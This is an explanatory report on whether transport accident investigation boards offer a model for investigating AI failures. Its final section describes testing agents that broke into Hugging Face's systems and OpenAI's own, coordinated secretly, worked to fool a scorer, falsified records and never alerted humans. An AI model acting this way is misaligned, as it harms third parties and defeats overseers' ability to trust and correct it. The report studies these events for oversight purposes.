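# Independent investigation of failures in general-purpose AI: what transport accident boards can teach

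## How a transport accident is investigated

An accident investigation board is a permanent public body that investigates accidents to prevent new ones. After an air crash, a derailment or a sinking, its investigators gather the evidence, work out why the accident happened, publish their findings and press the organisations involved to make changes. They do not decide who was at fault, and they have no power to punish or regulate. The best known board is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), founded in 1967.

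A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, and companies build it into many products. It works as an agent when it uses software tools to take actions over many steps. Some agents have exceeded their instructions, and some chatbots have harmed their users. Whether the transport accident boards' method would help explain such failures and prevent new ones depends on how the method works and how much of it relies on features specific to aircraft, ships and trains.

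### Why the investigator is not the regulator

The US government investigated air crashes for four decades before it had a separate board. Congress gave the job to the Department of Commerce in 1926, and the Civil Aeronautics Board took it over in 1940. In 1967 Congress merged the transport agencies into a new Department of Transportation and set up the NTSB, which worked independently but was part of the department for administrative purposes. According to the staff memo in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *National Transportation Safety Board Reauthorization* (2022), Congress expected one organisation with a clear mission to do more for safety than separate agencies for air, road, rail and sea.

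That arrangement lasted seven years. The department writes safety rules and, through the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), runs air traffic control, so an accident may expose a defect in its own rules or service. The House Committee memo gives this as the reason Congress thought full independence necessary. Under the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974, the NTSB became an agency separate from the department in 1975. Even an honest regulator has a stake in how a failure is explained if it approved the design or drew the flight route that failed.

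The president nominates the five members who head the board, and the Senate confirms them. In its *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* (2025), the NTSB asked for $145 million and reported 412 employees for a caseload of more than 1,300 new accidents a year. It may not regulate equipment, personnel or operations, or start enforcement action, so it cannot fine or ground an airline. It does hear appeals from pilots and mariners against penalties that other agencies have imposed. It does not investigate crimes, so if a crash turns out to be a criminal act, the FBI or the local police take the lead.

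A safety recommendation is a published, non-binding request to a named body to make a specific change. By September 2024 the NTSB had issued 15,555 of them to more than 2,500 recipients.

### What Annex 13 requires of other countries

When an aircraft crashes, it is often in a country other than the one where it was built, so investigators need common rules. These are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) keeps the annex up to date. The current edition, ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), gives a safety investigation the sole objective of preventing accidents and incidents, and expressly excludes apportioning blame or liability.

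*ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), published by the international pilots' federation IFALPA, summarises states' duties in investigating aircraft accidents. Each state must have an investigation authority that is independent of its aviation authorities and of anyone else who could interfere. The state where the accident happened opens the investigation, protects the evidence and notifies the states where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built. Each of those states may send an accredited representative with advisers, so the people who know the aircraft best get access even when the crash is on another continent.

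They also see the draft final report and have 30 days to comment, or 60 if they ask for more time. If the investigating state rejects a comment, it should append the comment to the report, where readers can see the disagreement. The final report should come out within twelve months if possible. If it takes longer, the state must publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident.

An investigator that is independent of the regulator may not be independent of the rest of the government. After accidents linked to suspected unlawful interference with aircraft raised doubts about whether investigators could finish their work, the ICAO Council amended its annex on accident investigation in March 2026 to prevent conflicts of interest from halting or compromising investigations (ICAO, 2026). A state can, for example, hand the investigation to another state or a regional body. The amendment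 applies only from 23 November 2028, according to Thormodsson's *Update from ICAO Accident Investigation Section*.

### From the first call to the published report

Every investigation begins with a notification and a decision about whether to investigate. Congress has charged the NTSB with investigating every civil aviation accident in the country, so for aviation that decision is mostly made in advance. Road crashes are far too numerous to investigate them all, so the NTSB chooses which ones to take on.

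For a major accident, the board sends a "Go Team" led by an investigator-in-charge and made up of specialists on a duty rota who must be reachable at any hour. According to the NTSB's post-accident guidance for companies (2024), the team sets up a command post near the site, usually in a hotel, and holds an organisational meeting to define the expert groups and name the outside organisations taking part. The groups then meet every evening to compare progress, without journalists or lawyers present.

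Each group investigates one subject. The structures group documents the wreckage and calculates impact angles, from which it can infer the aircraft's course and attitude before the crash. The powerplants group examines the engines. The NTSB defines human performance to include fatigue, medication, training, workload and the design of the equipment that people were using. Specialists on the flight data recorder and the cockpit voice recorder work at headquarters in Washington. Under the party system, manufacturers, operators and unions supply experts to the groups, and the board directs their work. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual* estimates that a large case can involve more than 100 specialists and a dozen such parties.

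The groups first establish a factual record, separate from any argument about causes. Each group's chair writes a factual report, the parties check it for accuracy, and it goes into a public file called the docket. NTSB staff then do the analysis and write the final report without the parties, as the NTSB explains in *The Party System*. The parties may submit proposed findings and recommendations, which also go into the docket. Because the facts are settled separately, an airline and a manufacturer that disagree about the cause can still agree on what the flight recorder shows.

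The analysis produces findings, which are individual numbered conclusions. The board uses these findings to determine the probable cause, its formal statement of what caused the accident. It separately lists contributing factors, which are conditions that made the accident more likely or worse but were not enough to cause it. Recommendations come last, and the board members vote on the whole report in a public meeting.

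Few accidents go through this whole process. The NTSB says in *The Investigative Process* that it handles about 1,200 aviation accidents and incidents a year, and an office director can approve a report under delegated authority. According to figures the House Committee published, the board members themselves adopted only 99 reports from 2016 to 2020 across all kinds of transport, including 16 on aviation. Those 99 reports took an average of 20.3 months.

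### The collision over the Potomac

At about 8:48 p.m. on 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet, American Airlines flight 5342, collided over the Potomac River half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter died. The following account comes from the NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

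The board learned of the crash by about nine o'clock, and a Go Team responded the next day. It formed fourteen investigative teams. Thirteen parties joined the investigation, including the FAA, the Army, the airline, the helicopter's manufacturer and the pilots' and controllers' unions. Canada, as the jet's state of manufacture, sent an accredited representative under Annex 13.

Navy salvage crews raised the wreckage under NTSB supervision, and investigators recovered data from the recorders of both aircraft. The helicopter's recorder stored neither position nor clock time, so investigators identified the moment of impact from its rotor speed and acceleration data and matched it to the impact time on the jet's recorder.

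Investigators used the recordings, radar data and interviews to reconstruct the last minutes. The jet was approaching runway 1 when the controller asked its crew to circle to runway 33 instead, which took it across the helicopter's route. About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet. The instructor pilot answered that he had it in sight and asked to keep clear of it by eye, a practice called visual separation. Because of poor radio reception, the helicopter crew had not heard that the jet was circling to the other runway. Some 20 seconds before impact, the controller asked whether the crew could see the jet and told them to pass behind it. One of the helicopter pilots pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds at that moment, which blocked the words "pass behind". The instructor again reported the jet in sight. The NTSB concluded that he had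 likely picked out the wrong aircraft from a row of lights in the night sky.

The collision happened at about 278 feet, on a helicopter route with a ceiling of 200 feet. The crew had flown too high and watched the wrong lights, and an investigation meant to assign blame could have stopped there. The NTSB's analysts asked why the crew was too high and found that the helicopter's altimeter, while within its permitted error, had probably read about 100 feet low. They also examined the route's safety margin and found that a helicopter flying at 200 feet over the east bank would have passed about 75 feet below a jet on the normal descent to runway 33.

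Investigators spent much of their time ruling out causes, including mechanical failure, weather, fatigue and the qualifications of both crews. They also ruled out a staff shortage in the tower, since enough controllers were present to handle helicopters and airplanes separately, but the supervisor had kept the two jobs combined. When investigators could not settle a point, they worded the finding to show the uncertainty, writing, for example, that the helicopter "might have received" a better warning if the jobs had been split. The NTSB found no evidence that any controller was impaired, but added that the support for this finding was weak because the FAA had never tested them for alcohol. The FAA also declined to hand over documents about the tower's official grading, saying they were outside the scope of the investigation.

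Analysts examined existing radar records of 944,179 commercial flights into and out of the airport between October 2021 and December 2024. They found 15,214 occasions, about 390 a month, on which an airliner and a helicopter had come within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. Not all of these were necessarily dangerous, since radar does not show whether a pilot was deliberately keeping clear by eye. In 85 of them, though, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy conceded in March 2025 that the data had already been available, The Banner reported.

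It was there in pieces, and several of the pieces looked harmless:

| Source of warning, as the NTSB compiled it | What it held for the Washington airport |
| --- | --- |
| Radar tracks, October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 close-proximity events in 944,179 operations |
| Pilots' voluntary reports, February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 close calls with helicopters among 16,116 reports |
| Controllers' mandatory reports, March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 close calls with helicopters among 172,518 reports |
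| Evasive-action orders from airliners' collision-avoidance systems, February 2020 to February 2025 | 13.9 per 10,000 flights, against 21.7 nationwide |
| Army near-miss reports, October 2019 to February 2025 | None |

The fourth row shows how a reasonable indicator can mislead. Washington looked safer than the average airport when measured by evasive-action orders, but the system does not issue these orders below 900 feet, where they would mostly be false alarms or hazards in themselves. The helicopter route met the runway approach well below that height. The airline and both unions told the NTSB that their safety data had not shown a heightened risk of this kind of collision. The FAA had less excuse, because it held the radar data, which nobody routinely aggregated, and its own controllers had raised concerns about the route.

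The board acted on this before it finished its final report. On 11 March 2025, six weeks after the crash, it issued two urgent recommendations, to close the stretch of route when runway 33 was in use and to find another route for helicopters. A three-day public hearing followed in the summer. On 27 January 2026 the members voted on a staff draft that, according to KTVZ, contained 48 recommendations. They adopted 50, along with 74 findings. The next day the NTSB published the main conclusions in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). The full report came out in the following weeks, and by March Congress was working on bills to carry out the recommendations.

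The NTSB's statement of probable cause lists the FAA's failures first. The agency had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach, had failed to review it regularly and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk, while the air traffic system relied too much on visual separation to keep traffic moving. The statement then lists the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear, the overloaded tower and the Army's failure to make its pilots aware of altimeter error. Of the 50 recommendations, 33 went to the FAA and eight to the Army. Congress had considered this kind of situation in 1974, when it separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA. Without that separation, the NTSB would have had to fault its own department.

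In a statement attached to the report, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy wrote that human error in complex systems "isn't a cause; it's a consequence". The report still includes individual errors. In one finding, the board criticises an assistant controller for taking notes when she should have been watching the sky, and in another it mentions the supervisor's complacency. The board named these lapses to explain them, and naming them carries no penalty.

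### Carrying the terms over to AI

ICAO's *Model Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation Act* (2013) defines an aviation incident as any occurrence short of an accident that affects or could affect safety, which includes near misses. AI failures seldom leave wreckage that would distinguish accidents from other events, so a different definition is more useful. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit its operator had set. An agent that enters a computer without permission has caused an incident, even if it damages nothing. A near miss is an event that could easily have become an incident but did not.

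A developer is a company that trains a model, and its role is roughly that of an aircraft manufacturer. A deployer is an organisation that uses a developer's model in a product or process, as an airline uses an aircraft. One company can be both developer and deployer. The closest equivalent to a flight recorder is the transcript, which records the model's instructions, reasoning, outputs and tool use during one run.

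Six elements of the transport model need testing against AI, and each could fail without the others:

- Trigger: which events start an investigation, and whether anyone can decline to open one.
- Independence: whether investigators can reach conclusions that embarrass the developer, the regulator or the government.
- Evidence: what records exist after a failure, who holds them, and whether investigators can compel their release.
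- Causal analysis: whether anyone can get from what a model did to why it did it, as the NTSB got from a helicopter at 278 feet to the design of a route.
- No blame: whether keeping fault out of the inquiry makes people more candid, and what it costs those who were harmed.
- Follow-up: what happens to a recommendation that nobody has to obey.

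## Whether investigation boards improve safety

The case for copying the transport boards rests largely on airlines' safety record. Worldwide, one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, according to MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*. Arnold Barnett, the MIT professor who calculated the figures with Jan Reig Torra, points out that the risk has roughly halved every decade. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counts one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

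Boards cannot take all the credit for this. Barnett set out to measure the trend rather than explain it, and the causes he suggests include collision-avoidance systems and better training as well as the work of the FAA and the NTSB. Jet engines also fail less often than the piston engines they replaced, and airlines have their own reasons to be careful because they lose customers after a crash. There is also no period without investigations to compare with, since the US government has investigated air crashes since 1926. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) reprints figures showing that American Airlines' accident rate fell from 24.8 per million departures in 1957–60 to 14.2 in 1961–65, before the NTSB existed.

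Airlines under the same board can also have very different safety records. *Airline Safety*, a study of jet travel up to 1986, compared established US carriers with those that entered the market after deregulation. Both groups could read the same NTSB reports, but in 1979–86 the new carriers as a group had twelve times the death risk per flight. Most of the new carriers still had no fatal accidents.

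### What researchers have managed to isolate

Haunschild and Sullivan came closer to the question by asking which accidents airlines learn from. They took 310 US commercial airlines and the 1,346 accidents and incidents that the NTSB recorded for them between 1983 and 1997. Two coders read the reports and sorted the causes into 23 categories. For each event the researchers then calculated how varied the causes were:

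H = −Σ Pᵢ ln Pᵢ

Pᵢ is the share of causes in category i. An accident with a single cause scores 0. Two mechanical faults and a pilot error score 0.64, while a mechanical fault, a pilot error and a maintenance error score 1.10.

The researchers used regression to test whether airlines whose accidents and incidents had more varied causes over the previous three years went on to have fewer of them. They controlled for each airline's size, age and profits, and for the number and severity of its past events. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of causes within individual events was associated with 0.88 fewer events per 100,000 departures. The same increase in variety across all of an airline's events was associated with 1.66 fewer. Both differences are large relative to the average of 4.07.

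Pilot errors fell as well, which fits the explanation Haunschild and Sullivan favour. They argue that an airline can blame the pilot if it keeps having the same kind of accident, but has to look for shared causes when its accidents vary. One executive told them about a pilot who took off without de-icing and a maintenance crew that forgot to refit engine covers. The two accidents seemed unrelated until the airline noticed that everyone involved had been hurrying, because the company prized punctual departures.

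This only indirectly supports the boards' practice of looking beyond the last person to touch the controls. Every event in the sample was already in the NTSB's database, so there was no uninvestigated group to compare. The researchers could not separate what airlines learned from the board's reports from what they learned through their own inquiries. The benefit also appeared mainly in airlines with simple fleets. Airlines with many types of aircraft gained more from the experience of others and from general improvements in technology.

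Evidence that airlines learn from each other is more helpful to the boards' case, because an airline has to find out about a rival's crash from someone else. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) used data on 64 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines became safer after their own accidents and after other airlines' accidents, Newswise reported, but they learned less reliably from near misses. They therefore missed many chances to learn, since Madsen says 68 percent of commercial flights have at least one potentially hazardous error.

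A cleaner test would compare accidents that a board investigated with similar ones that it did not. Road crashes might allow this, since the NTSB investigates only a few of them, but it does not choose them at random, so the two groups would differ before any investigation began.

### Half the final reports are missing

In November 2026 Mark Searle, IATA's global director of safety, said that states publish final reports on only about half of the accidents they investigate under Annex 13, which requires a final report. "I don't think 50% is acceptable," he told Reuters (*Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say*, Reuters story in Claims Journal, 2026).

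Estimates of the share of investigations completed range from 52 to 63 percent, depending on the source and the years covered. ACVFFI (2025), a federation of crash victims' families, used IATA statistics to show that states had completed 140 of 268 investigations into accidents from 2018 to 2023, or 52 percent. A paper by IATA, ICCAIA and IFALPA, which represent airlines, manufacturers and pilots, put the share at 57 percent for the same years. IATA's own figure for 2019–2023 is 63 percent. The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit group, found final reports for about 58 percent of airline accidents between 2020 and 2024 but only 41 percent of the fatal ones, according to Ryan (2026), in *Half of International Air Accident Probes Lack Final Reports*. Some of those investigations may have needed more time, but fatal accidents are the ones from which other airlines most need to learn.

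The same rule applies everywhere, so something else must explain the differences between regions. Hassan Shahidi, head of the Flight Safety Foundation, says that countries usually blame a shortage of expert staff, and that some cases are sensitive because investigators suspect someone brought the plane down on purpose. China has not yet published a final report on the 2022 China Eastern crash.

Money and attention seem to help authorities finish their reports. In 2025, ICAO's regional office in South America set up a public list of final reports and contacted every authority with a pending case. It also gave Bolivia and Paraguay technical help with their oldest investigations, which has led to two finished reports so far. By August 2026, states in the region had published 28 of 35 reports on accidents since 2016, according to ICAO's *From Numbers to Data* (2026). Some of the 28 would probably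 have appeared anyway, and ICAO gives no figure for the period before this effort.

IATA's figures also allow a rough check on whether regions that finish more reports have fewer accidents:

| Region | Share of investigations completed, 2019–2023 | Accidents per million flights, 2021–2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Africa | 19% | 9.37 |
| Commonwealth of Independent States | 81% | 2.26 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 60% | 2.02 |
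| North America | 78% | 1.33 |
| Europe | 75% | 1.11 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 67% | 1.01 |
| Asia-Pacific | 68% | 0.99 |
| North Asia | 67% | 0.18 |

Africa fits the theory, but the former Soviet states completed the largest share of reports and have the second-worst accident rate. The comparison is crude, because IATA groups investigations by where the accident happened and accident rates by where the airline is registered. The two columns might also not match because countries benefit from investigations they did not carry out. For example, a report published in Canada can lead a manufacturer to change an aircraft that flies in Kenya. This makes the value of any one board hard to measure, and it means that a country that leaves its reports unfinished bears only part of the resulting harm.

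### The Chemical Safety Board

Outside transport, the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) is a close copy of the NTSB. Congress created it in 1990, and it began work in 1998. The president appoints its members and the Senate confirms them. They investigate accidents at fixed industrial sites and can subpoena evidence, but they cannot fine anyone. Congress wanted a separate body because it believed agencies that enforce rules tend to look for broken rules and miss other causes.

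By January 2017 the CSB had issued 788 recommendations and closed 599 of them, including some that the recipients refused. One successful recommendation followed a 2010 explosion at the Kleen Energy power plant in Connecticut, which was under construction. Workers were cleaning pipes by blowing natural gas through them when the gas ignited, killing six people. According to the CSB's list of its successes, the International Code Council, a private body that writes model building codes, changed its fire and fuel gas codes to prohibit the practice after the board's investigation.

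The board has had less success persuading federal regulators. In 2002 it finished a two-year study of 167 serious accidents with reactive chemicals, which can release heat or gas violently if a process gets out of control. More than half involved chemicals that the federal process-safety rules did not cover. The board called for broader rules, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *2-year staff investigation points to gaps in OSHA and industry standards*. Twenty years later, the workplace safety regulator OSHA was still asking for comments on whether to extend its rules to these hazards.

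The board has also had management problems. In 2011 its inspector general reviewed its response to earlier audit findings and told it to keep tracking the unresolved ones. Its chair resigned in 2015 after congressional hearings on mismanagement. President Trump's budgets have repeatedly proposed closing the board, from the 2018 budget to the 2026 budget. Congress kept funding it despite the early proposals.

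### England's health care investigators

England set up the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB) in 2016, with advice from air accident investigators. At first it belonged to the National Health Service (NHS), whose failures it investigated. In October 2023 it became the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), an independent public agency. It can enter premises and demand documents, and it keeps what witnesses tell it confidential.

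*How can specialist investigation agencies inform system-wide learning for patient safety?* (Crompton, Waring and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 33 people inside and outside HSIB between 2019 and 2021. Investigators said that hospital staff relaxed when they heard they were not talking to a regulator. Other parts of the transport model had not transferred so well. HSIB had no agreed method of analysis, and some staff said they used "hunches" to get from one patient's case to a national problem. Nobody in the health service was responsible for checking whether anyone carried out HSIB's recommendations. HSIB's leaders helped to design the study and its chief executive co-wrote the paper, so the criticism is more persuasive than the praise.

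Peerally, Sutton and colleagues (2026), in *From safety science to operational reality*, examined 22 HSIB reports from 2021 and 2022 and rated 36 of the 39 recommendations weak, three intermediate and none strong. They used a scale developed for US veterans' hospitals, which puts training and new policies at the bottom and measures that design out a hazard at the top. All five recommendations from the investigation into oxygen problems during the Covid-19 pandemic were rated weak, although engineers can alter the tanks and pipes that supply a hospital's oxygen.

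The grades describe the type of action, not its results, and a national policy might still lead a hospital to take stronger action. Peerally and colleagues' interviews with investigators and with the national bodies that receive recommendations are less encouraging. Investigators admitted to softening proposals that recipients called unachievable. Recipients complained that the reports came without costs or a business case, and that they were "drowning" in recommendations from so many organisations. *Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation*, a review, found the same weakness in local hospital investigations, and little agreement on how to judge whether recommendations work. The weakness may therefore be due less to HSIB than to the difficulty of changing a health service.

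The government now plans to abolish HSSIB. Clause 59 of the Health Bill, put forward in May 2026, would move its work into the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects and penalises health care providers. Nuffield Trust's *What does the Health Bill do* (2026) explains that an "internal wall" would protect confidential evidence. The government argues in its fact sheet, *Health Bill* (2026), that the merger would remove duplication and make responsibility for safety clearer.

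The CQC itself warned that the merger risked a conflict of interest and threatened the confidentiality of evidence, according to Healthcare Management's *Health Bill risks 'patient safety bonfire', Lib Dems claim*. It also said that it could find itself on both sides of a High Court case, according to HSJ's *CQC warns Health Bill could leave it fighting itself in court*. Pulse reports that the government has promised to delay the merger until it is satisfied that the CQC has recovered from two damning reviews in 2024. In 1974 Congress did the opposite with the NTSB, separating it from the Department of Transportation.

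### The Cyber Safety Review Board

Of the boards modeled on transport accident boards, the Cyber Safety Review Board is the closest to one for AI, because it investigated failures in software that a few large companies make and millions of people use. President Biden ordered its creation in May 2021, after Russian hackers entered government networks through a product from the software company SolarWinds. The Department of Homeland Security launched it in February 2022 with 15 part-time members, some of them senior officials and others employees of technology and security companies, who all kept their jobs while serving. The chair, Robert Silvers, was an under secretary of the department, and the deputy chair, Heather Adkins, was a security executive at Google.

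The board had few of the NTSB's powers. It could not subpoena documents or witnesses, so it relied on companies to cooperate. It did not control its caseload, since the president or the secretary of homeland security could tell it what to review. Its staff and money came from the department's cybersecurity agency, which also helps respond to the kind of attack the board examined. In 2023 the department asked Congress to make the board permanent and give it limited subpoena power, but Congress did not pass the proposal.

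Biden's order told the board to begin with the SolarWinds attack, but it never did, Craig Silverman reported for ProPublica in 2024. Officials said others had already studied the attack closely. Silverman's reporting suggested that a full review could have exposed a weakness in a Microsoft product that the hackers had exploited to move deeper into their victims' networks.

The board completed three reviews. In July 2022 it reported on a flaw in Log4j, a free component that programmers had built into a vast number of other products. The report drew on information from nearly 80 organisations and warned that vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or longer. A year later the board reported on Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, some of them teenagers, who got into well-defended companies largely by tricking employees and hijacking phone numbers. Neither review required the board to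 find fault with one powerful company.

The US Cyber Safety Review Board's third review examined an intrusion into Microsoft's email service. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. They had obtained a Microsoft signing key, which let them create login credentials that Microsoft's systems accepted as genuine. The key dated from 2016 and was meant only for consumer accounts, but another flaw meant it also worked on government and business accounts. The State Department discovered the intrusion because it had written its own rule for spotting unusual access and paid extra for detailed activity logs, which most customers did not have.

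The board's report, *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), traces these events to decisions inside Microsoft, much as the NTSB would. Microsoft had been replacing its consumer keys by hand. It stopped replacing them in 2021, after the process caused a major outage, and had no system to warn staff that an old key was still active. The board found that other cloud providers had safeguards that Microsoft lacked. It concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and called the company's security culture inadequate. It made 25 recommendations to Microsoft, other cloud providers and the government.

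The board also made Microsoft correct its public explanation of the theft. In September 2023 the company had said that the hackers probably got the key from a file left behind by a crashed system. By November it had told the board that it had no evidence of this, but it did not correct the explanation until March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. The board never learned how the key was stolen, because Microsoft did not know.

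A part-time panel without subpoena power had produced a report that embarrassed one of the world's largest companies. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a House committee in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report, and Microsoft tied part of its executives' pay to security. But Microsoft had much to lose by refusing to help, because the US government was both a victim of the attack and a very large customer. A company that sold little to the government could have refused to answer, and the board could not have compelled it to.

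Members who worked in the industry brought expertise that the government would have struggled to hire, but also conflicts of interest. Adkins, who worked at Google, stood aside from the Microsoft review because the two companies compete, and Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, acted as deputy chair. Google soon cited the report in its pitch to Microsoft's government customers. Witnesses at a Senate hearing in January 2024 had already criticised the part-time membership and called for clearer rules on conflicts.

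The board ended on 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, when the acting secretary of homeland security dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees. It was in the middle of its fourth review, which covered the Chinese break-ins at US telephone companies known as Salt Typhoon. The acting secretary needed only a memo to dismiss the members because no law protected them or the board.

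### Which elements seem to have mattered

The best-supported claim for the boards is that they uncover facts that would otherwise stay hidden. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, is a useful comparison because its founders modelled it on aviation's shared accident records but had no investigators to supply them. Volunteers rely mostly on news stories. When Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed the database in *From Incidents to Insights*, it held 962 incidents, and critics had complained that the entries contained too little technical detail to help developers avoid repeating the mistakes. Since the editors began looking for official responses from the companies involved, only 5.8 percent of new incidents have had one. More detail was available about the first death of a pedestrian in a crash with a self-driving car. Investigators had published reports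 on it, and the safety researcher Carl Macrae identified 24 detailed sources of risk from the public record.

A secure legal footing comes next, although the evidence is only a few case histories. The chemical board has outlasted repeated attempts to close it because its existence depends on Congress. Ministers need an act of Parliament to abolish HSSIB, but the Cyber Safety Review Board had no such protection. Permanent, expert staff probably matter too, judging by the reasons countries give for unfinished air accident reports and by HSIB's early struggles with its methods.

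Recommendations worked best when one organisation could make the change itself and had a reason to, as was true of Microsoft after the email intrusion and the code writers after Kleen Energy. They worked less well when they required a new federal rule or the agreement of many parts of a health service. There are only a few examples, and the Kleen Energy case comes from the board's own list of successes.

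Evidence that boards reduce harm is much weaker. The airline studies suggest that companies learn from their own and other companies' accidents, and learn more when the causes vary. They do not show how many accidents would have happened without the NTSB. There is no comparable estimate of whether the three boards modelled on transport boards have reduced explosions, patient injuries or email theft.

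## The outside investigation of OpenAI's agents in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No investigation board had the job of finding out why. OpenAI investigated the incident itself and also let in three researchers from two outside evaluators, organisations that examine a developer's models or practices, usually by agreement. Two of them, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, work at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, joined as a contractor to METR and is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control.

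The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published their findings on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own. OpenAI set many of the terms, so the case shows what outsiders can learn when their access depends on the company they are investigating.

### What the agents did

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises that measures how well a model can attack software. In each exercise, an agent must use one specified weakness to break into a program and bring back a piece of data as proof. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. It ran the agents in an environment it believed was isolated. On 7 July it began launching tens of thousands of agents, some with enough computing budget to run for days.

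*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traces much of the trouble to exercises that could not be solved in the intended way. ExploitGym's creators think this is true of 30 to 40 percent of them. Stuck agents looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for one another in a shared internal system. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

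Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct proof for any exercise, so they did not need Hugging Face to get the answers. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they reasoned that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had taken a shortcut. OpenAI was not running that check, so they could have scored full marks by submitting those proofs. Instead, hundreds of them worked on ways to fool the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked.

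The agents got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, and the company shut them out on 13 July. When it announced the break-in on 16 July, it described more than 17,000 automated actions, KQED reported. OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked the next day whether the attack had affected its data. On 20 July, after a separate security alert, OpenAI found evidence that the attackers were its own agents.

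Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One noted that the exercise was impossible and that its peers were already attacking, and concluded that it should carry on. The investigators searched the transcripts for agents that had considered alerting a human. They found between three and six, but none of them went on to do it.

### What OpenAI agreed to

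METR had published a proposal for investigations of this kind on 28 July. According to The Decoder, it wanted outsiders to establish how the agents had behaved, then look for root causes, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR accepted that this could take weeks or months, and suggested that narrower investigations could establish the basic facts sooner.

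The next day it agreed with OpenAI on a narrow one, limited to seven questions. The investigators could ask which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. Those six were close to questions METR had proposed. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the exercises had contributed to the misbehaviour.

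The agreement left out three subjects from METR's proposal: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training and how it could be corrected. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, the company's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the agents' use of improvised message boards during training, which began in May, and their compromise of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. In practice, nearly all the evidence came from 7 July or later. The NTSB found part of the explanation for the Potomac collision in radar records from more than three years earlier, which similar date limits would have excluded.

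METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but the investigators accepted free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the data, which they estimate was worth about $400,000. OpenAI gave them transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning, and they spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask the company for what they wanted.

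The investigators also could not run the main model. About 95 percent of the attacking agents used an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable way to contain a model that had just attacked another company, but it prevented the investigators from changing one condition at a time, such as giving the model only solvable exercises, to see whether it still misbehaved.

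OpenAI had a contractual redaction right, which let it remove information from the outside report before publication. The right covered everything that was not already public, except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. OpenAI used it to withhold some details of how it had trained and used the main model, and also allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The private version of the report contained more than 100, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others.

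The investigators' one safeguard against misleading cuts was a required statement at the top of the report on whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text did not acknowledge. The published statement says it had not. OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and the investigators changed the structure, emphasis and tone in response. NTSB staff, by contrast, write their analysis without the parties.

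### How the report changed over three visits

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice. The evidence available to them changed each time.

| Visit | Evidence | What the investigators could establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts, then about 200 more; the full message board arrived late on the last day | Little with confidence, since they did not know how complete the data was |
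| 5–6 August | The same transcripts, about 285 in all | The main types of message and how agents reasoned about ethics, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
| 15–16 August | 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, for a total of about 1,300 | The order of events, which agents directed the work, and that some agents had falsified their records |

After the first visit, on 3 August, the investigators sent OpenAI a list of the further data they would need to be sure they had seen everything relevant. They offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gap in their report. OpenAI chose that option, saying that collecting the data would take too long.

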